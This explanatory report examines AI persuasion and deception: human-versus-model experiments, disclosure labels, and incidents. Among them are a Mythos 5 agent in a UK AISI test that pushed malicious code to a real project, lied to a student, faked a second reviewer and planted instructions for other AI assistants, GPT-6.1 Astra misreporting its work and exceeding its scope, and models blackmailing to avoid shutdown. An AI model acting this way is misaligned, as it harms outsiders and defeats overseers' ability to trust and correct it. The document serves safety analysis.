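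Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won partly by sounding certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, and in their analysis this accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall 7.6-point lead. This explanation doesn't seem to hold generally, because in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models used fewer such words than people, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' lead. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per question as the human persuaders, but the evidence that this helped was weak.

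The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of people and lost about one point with each question, leaving it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had rejected a wrong answer from Claude and remained confident in the right one, they followed 60.5% of its advice, compared with 72.6% before. Catching a human persuader in the same way did not change how often they followed that person's advice. Quiz takers could check some of the claims against what they already knew, which is much harder in a discussion of policy.

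*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that models don't outperform people, and that differences in context explain much of the variation. The results for DeepSeek fit this pattern. The size of a model's lead depends on the model, the task and the people it competes with, so the 2026 results don't show that every model will beat every person.

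### A week of friendly messages

Fraud often depends on trust that builds over a longer period. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend people online and later persuade them to put money into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) compared a model with human operators in a harmless version of such a scam. Each of 22 participants texted two partners for seven days. They believed both were people, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the end of the week, each partner asked the participant to install an app.

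Participants reported more trust in the model than in the human partner (*p* = 0.007), mainly because they felt closer to it. Their ratings of the two partners' reliability did not differ significantly. Forty-six percent installed the app the model recommended, compared with 18% for the app the human partner recommended.

With 22 participants, these percentages represent about ten people and four people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The requests also differed, since the model recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, each with a different excuse. Some participants may just have preferred the productivity app. The result for trust is stronger, although ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.

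The human baseline was also weak. The partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular duties, so they had much less practice than professional scammers. An ethics board approved the deception, and Gressel and colleagues watched the chats for signs of distress and told everyone the truth afterwards. For ethical reasons, they also left out real scammers, kept the conversations platonic, and used an app in place of money, so the study can't show how many people would give their savings to a language model.

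Patience is the most natural explanation for the model's success, though the study didn't test it. *Artificial Influence* predicted that machines would have an advantage because they never tire of talking. Participants sent the model 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything. But a staff member with other things to do may have written less than a motivated human scammer would, and participants may have talked more to the partner they already preferred. Giving both partners the same limit on the number and length of their messages would help separate patience from other skills.

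The model's success also depended on passing as human. A few participants became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted the model's explanations, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. After learning that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Levine's truth-default theory offers a similar explanation, that the signs were there all week but participants had no reason to look for them.

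Friendly conversation also gives automatic filters little to detect, because each message can look harmless when the deception lies in the sender's motive for being kind. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none detected the scam. One had caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain obvious threats.

### Does persuasion survive disclosure?

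Telling people they are talking to a machine makes little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that a campaign was supposedly using to promote it. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, similar to those European Union law now requires. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order not to reveal its goal.

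| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The sample was large enough to rule out that the label alone had an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

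Revealing the chatbot's instructions cut its effect by about half. People who were shown them thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Persuasion comes closest to hiding a role here, because the chatbot got about half of its influence from hiding its aim, although almost everyone knew it was a machine.

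It is unclear which part of the notice worked. The conversation was presented to every group as outreach from a campaign for the policy, so people already had some idea of its purpose. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal may have put them off more than learning the goal itself. The notice also depends on the campaign being honest about its instructions, and a scammer would have no reason to show one.

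Weaker notices may not help. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots steered shoppers towards particular products. This succeeded 61.2% of the time without labels and 55.5% of the time with labels modelled on those in online shops, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels may still have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

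Models would probably still be more persuasive than people if they were labelled as AI. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't test this directly, because participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. But in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, 91% of those paired with Claude recognised it as an AI, and it was still more persuasive than the human persuaders. About half of the people paired with a human thought their partner was a machine, and they followed the advice as often as the others did.

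Disclosing a model's aim puts it to a harder test than the human persuaders faced, because none of these experiments disclosed a human persuader's aim. If disclosure halved the models' effect of about 13 points and left the human effect unchanged, the models would do slightly worse than the canvassers and debaters. But people would presumably also resist a debater whose instructions they had read, so the models might keep their lead.

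## What do the results imply for deployed systems?

A model that plays Mafia well can harm someone outside a game only if several other conditions hold. It must have a goal that calls for concealment, whether someone gives it that goal or the goal arises while it works on something else. It must be willing and able to deceive, the people it deals with must suspect nothing, and any checks must fail to catch the deception in time. Games mostly test the ability to deceive. Evidence about the other conditions comes from elsewhere, and it grew much stronger in July 2026, when an agent in a British government test tried to deceive real people without being told to.

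Which conditions are in doubt depends on who wants the deception.

| Condition | Game of Mafia | Scammer's bot | Agent with an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that calls for concealment | The rules supply it | The scammer supplies it | Has to arise during the task |
| Willingness to deceive | The prompt asks for it | The scammer picks a model that complies | The model has to resort to deception unasked |
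| Ability | What the game tests | Many attempts make up for a low success rate | Matters more, since there may be only one attempt |
| Unsuspecting audience | No, everyone knows that killers are present | Usually | Usually |
| No check that catches it | Votes and deaths give some evidence | Banks, platforms and friends may step in | Reviewers, logs and monitors may catch it |

The chance that one attempt causes harm is a product:

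P(harm) = P(goal) × P(deceives) × P(succeeds) × P(no check catches it)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, and P(succeeds) depends on both the model's skill and how suspicious the audience is. For a scammer's bot, the first two factors are close to 1. For an agent that books travel or fixes software, both may be very small, in which case even a model that deceives very well does little harm.

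The formula also shows why a model needn't be better than people at deception to be dangerous. Suppose a human scammer can work on 200 people a month and defrauds one in 50, while a model defrauds only one in 500 but can write to 20,000. The model defrauds 40 people a month and the human four, although the model's success rate is a tenth of the human's. A human baseline is more informative when an agent gets only one attempt, for example when it has to get a single reviewer to approve sabotaged code.

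### Ability and inclination

Kao and colleagues see their Mafia results as a safety warning, since companies already use agents to conduct interviews and run small businesses. But the deception was assigned, and an agent that refused to mislead anyone would have played badly. The results therefore can't show whether a model deceives whenever deception helps or only on request.

To measure how inclined a model is to deceive, researchers have to avoid instructing it to do so. Casey and colleagues did this in Four Bridges, where models kept quiet about a danger, or lied about it, for their own gain in 73% of runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. In an earlier round of the same research, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers design scenarios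 like these to bring out failures, so the results show that a model will sometimes choose to deceive, but not how often this happens in everyday work.

Most of the game results also come from models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models persuade better than expert debaters and often pass as human when given the right persona, so the old results may understate what current models can do. They could also overstate it. More capable models weren't reliably better killers in Mini-Mafia, the players and detectors that try to catch them have improved too, and developers keep changing how their models respond to requests to deceive. Settling the question would require new games with current models.

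Games also last longer than many real deceptions. A fraudulent message may need to work for only a few minutes, so the first day of Mafia is the closest comparison. After one day, Kao and colleagues' detector identified at least one mafia player in 11 of 35 model games (31.4%) and 13 of 28 human games (46.4%). This gap is more than twice the gap for all days combined, and the detector did worse than random guessing on the model games. But chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time, and the human transcripts already included a night killing, which cleared one player.

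### An agent invents a colleague

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has documented the clearest case of a model deceiving people without being told to. In July 2026, it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

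According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 noticed that a real developer's email address used an internet domain that also appeared in the records of its test environment. The agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through the developer's software, so it proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to one of the developer's open-source projects. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, found the code and posted a public warning.

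The agent replied that the change was harmless and edited it to look that way. It also opened a second account and posed as another user who had reviewed the change and liked it. Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The project's maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

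The agent was better at passing as human and at persuading than at hiding its role. In a Reuters interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, Demir said he took the agent for a person because he could tell that it was lying. Two accounts that agreed with each other also made him less sure of himself. But the agent couldn't hide its purpose from someone who could run the code, whereas Mafia players can't open a file that reveals another player's role.

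The case is also evidence about the first two conditions, goal and willingness. AISI never told the agents to deceive anyone. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed.

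How often this happens is much less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

The nine runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages inviting others on the same exercise to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some of the runs may therefore have come from one agent's idea. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions it counted to a single sustained effort. Some of those actions were aimed at software rather than people, so nine in 43 isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 lies to people, even under these conditions.

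### Real people treated as part of the exercise

If the agent took Demir and the maintainer for characters in a simulation, its lies would be closer to a wolf's lies in Werewolf than to fraud. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it did, using simulated copies of the exercise. The researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether going ahead would cause harm.

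Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm real people when asked directly, but it frequently attacked anyway when left to carry on from the same situation. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

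The model's written reasoning often gave invalid grounds for concluding that the people were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that simulated people were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task. A more mundane explanation is that a model trained in thousands of artificial environments learns that "this is simulated" is nearly always correct, and says so out of habit. Habit alone doesn't explain why the same model answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, although a direct question may have made it pay attention to evidence it had overlooked.

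Either explanation weakens the usual defence of assigned deception. Lying in Mafia is harmless because every player has agreed to it. But a model's lies in the game are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere only if it treats the game differently from other situations, and Mythos 5 often didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

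The problem varies between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the incident from a point partway through the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than nine in 43 because every replay began inside a run that had already gone wrong. The other models continued from a history that Mythos 5 had written, so their low rates may not show what they would have done in a run of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

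AISI says that the models it tested aren't publicly available in that configuration, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The incident shows that a capable agent can develop a goal that calls for deception and may act on it, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with the usual safeguards.

### Misreporting its own work

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

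This kind of deception requires none of the skills that the games or chat experiments measure. The user already knows that the agent is a machine and doesn't have to be persuaded of anything. The agent only has to report that it ran a test it never ran, and the user has no reason to doubt it. Levine's truth-default theory predicts that most users would believe the report. Agents probably also have more opportunities for this kind of deception than for anything resembling Mafia, since every agent that does a job has to report on it.

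The size of the increase in deception isn't public. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described worse results on two safety evaluations, but that the report didn't name them. "More deceptive" could describe a rise from 1% to 2% of tasks or from 10% to 40%.

Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. AISI attributed its incident partly to an agent that kept looking for a way through. If training for persistence produces both the success on difficult tasks and the misbehaviour, models may become more inclined to deceive as they become more useful, without anyone intending it. Two cases are weak evidence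 for such a trend, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour. This can work only to the extent that the reward process distinguishes accurate reports from false ones. If it can't, a plausible false report earns the same reward as a true one, and the training may make the deception harder to detect.

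### When people want the deception

This uncertainty about a model's inclinations doesn't apply when a person is behind the deception. In the best-known covert campaign, an academic experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for months on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. The accounts had posted well over a thousand comments, and in some they claimed a personal history that gave their arguments weight, such as work as a trauma counsellor or experience of sexual assault. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody there had agreed to take part in the experiment.

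After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their draft, which reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. That ratio overstates the gap in skill, because people who comment on a forum in passing aren't all trying hard to persuade, unlike the paid debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The draft also reported that no user had suggested that an AI might be writing the comments. This fits Levine's theory better than any laboratory result does, because these readers had no warning.

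The Reddit bots combined all three abilities: they passed as human, persuaded people, and hid a role, since readers took them for fellow forum members rather than part of an experiment. The romance-baiting study used the same combination on individuals over a week. Paid online surveys are an easier target because nobody questions respondents closely, and each completed questionnaire earns money. A model that fills in a thousand of them only has to look like an ordinary person to an automatic check.

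A model could limit such misuse by admitting that it is a machine when someone asks. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character. But people have to think of asking, and Demir had no reason to because he believed he had caught a human hacker. A model can also give a false impression without denying that it is an AI, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Liu and colleagues' quiz when it claimed to remember a history of science class. A useful test would vary how sincerely people ask and whether the operator has told the model to pose as a person, and would count evasions separately from denials. It would also have to include models that anyone can download and retrain, since a scammer whose model admits to being a machine can switch to another.

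### When the audience is other agents

Companies increasingly have agents check the work of other agents, so the target of a deception may be another agent. Games played only by models are poor evidence about deceiving people, but they are closer to this case. Ten copies of GPT-4o playing Mafia somewhat resemble a workplace where copies of one model write, review and approve each other's work. GPT-4-Turbo named both mafia players in nine of the 111 model transcripts (8.1%), which is better than the 2.2% expected from guessing but too low for a reviewer to be relied on. A reviewer in a workplace could also read files and logs, not just conversation.

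Some of the deceptions in the AISI incident were aimed at machines. The Mythos 5 agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and follow them. Such an attack doesn't need a convincing persona, since the assistant only has to mistake the instructions for legitimate ones. Cooperation between agents is a separate risk. The agents that picked up the accounts left by an earlier one joined in without being deceived. A company that relies on one agent to report another would get no report if the two cooperated in this way.

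He and colleagues argue that agreeable models need particular attention because a cooperative manner could hide harmful aims during safety tests, while an assertive model would reveal them. They recommend measuring agreeableness before release. Their Werewolf results offer some support, but agreeableness would be nearly useless as a filter, since companies want their assistants to be agreeable and almost none of those assistants has harmful aims to hide. The agent in the AISI incident argued with Demir in public and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change, so it wasn't especially accommodating, and its behavior gave Demir and the maintainer more to examine.

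### What disclosure laws reach

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires companies to design systems that talk to people to inform them that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left this duty in place. American states have narrower laws. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks.

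Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves work on companies that want to obey them. An airline's chatbot will say that it is a chatbot, so customers will know what kind of source they are relying on. A labeling requirement won't deter a scammer who is already committing fraud. Authorities could still act against the firms that sell such bots, if those firms do business in Europe and the authorities can find them.

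The laws' wording leaves other gaps. California's law probably wouldn't have covered the Reddit experiment, which wasn't meant to sell anything or win votes. Utah's protects only people suspicious enough to ask. Article 50 applies to systems intended to interact with people, and nobody intended the agent in AISI's hacking exercise to write to a student in Texas. It is unclear how the duty applies to a general-purpose agent that starts contacting strangers without being told to.

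A bigger limitation is that these laws mostly require disclosing that a chatbot is a machine, not what it has been instructed to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot became less persuasive only when its instructions were revealed. Requiring companies to publish what they have told a chatbot to promote would therefore probably reduce covert persuasion more than a clearer label would. It would do nothing about Astra's kind of deception, where the instructions are harmless and the false report comes from the model.

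### Thresholds for manipulation

Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards once a model reaches them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025 and left it to its rules on how people may use its products. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers of the most advanced models should assess.

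Such a threshold could catch a sudden jump in ability, such as a model that reliably talked people out of their savings. It works poorly for harm that builds up from many small deceptions, because no single conversation does severe harm. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how hard it is to set the threshold. Models in them already beat champion debaters, but most of the effect faded within months, and nobody has worked out how much opinion change amounts to severe harm.

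Manipulation thresholds also measure what a model can do for a person who misuses it. Mythos 5 might have looked harmless by that standard because it failed to get its code accepted. The alarming part was its willingness to invent a second user, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

### Testing concealment before release

Astra shows that test results can lead a company to stop a release. OpenAI didn't need a human baseline for that decision because it compared the model with its predecessor and found that the new one was worse. Comparison with people is useful when a company wants to know whether its existing checks will work against models. For example, a bank that catches most human fraudsters would want to know whether a model gets past its staff more often. To find out, it would need people and models to attempt the same deception against the same staff under the same rules.

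A test should measure an agent's inclination to deceive separately from its ability, by giving it an ordinary task with an unmentioned opportunity to deceive. AISI's experience suggests including tasks that the agent can't finish honestly, since failure seems to bring out behaviour that easy tasks don't. The tester also needs a way to check what happened, such as comparing the agent's report with a log.

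Even if a model deceives nobody in *n* independent test runs, its true rate of deception could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, and an agent with that rate would deceive its users about 3,000 times in a million jobs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Mythos 5 often reasoned that it was in a simulation, and if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass without being safe.

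The most realistic test is also the riskiest, because an unsuspecting audience is one of the conditions for harm. People also can't consent to a deception in advance without learning of it. An ethics board approved the deception in the romance-baiting study, but AISI's agents found their own audience on the open internet. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That rules out testing on strangers, so future tests will probably use simulated people or informed volunteers, and will measure the effect of an unsuspecting audience less well.

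### Identity checks and ordinary review

A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a person. This would have made it harder for the Mythos 5 agent to produce a second user who agreed with the first, and harder for the Zurich researchers to appear as many different people. But proof of identity doesn't show who is typing. Someone can hand a verified account to a bot, or steal one, and a survey respondent with a valid passport can still paste in a model's answers. Identity checks also burden honest people who have good reasons to write under another name. They are most useful where the harm comes from one operator posing as many people.

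Monitoring can catch what an agent does while it works for a company, but no company's monitor will see a model that a scammer runs on their own computer. The behaviour at AISI went on between 25 and 28 July, and its security team noticed only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's claim that its own internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but outsiders haven't confirmed this. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a difficulty for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. If the agent writes that real targets are simulated, the monitor has to recognise that they are real.

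Reviewing the work itself stopped the AISI agent, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a machine or a liar. Demir was wrong about who he was arguing with and for a while unsure whether he was right, but he reached the correct verdict by running the code. The same approach works when people can compare an agent's report with a log, or when a bank can check a caller's story by ringing a known number. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance. A model can also produce proposed changes, reports and messages far faster than people can check them. Review offers little protection against a stranger who only wants to be liked, or in an argument about policy, where there is no test to run.
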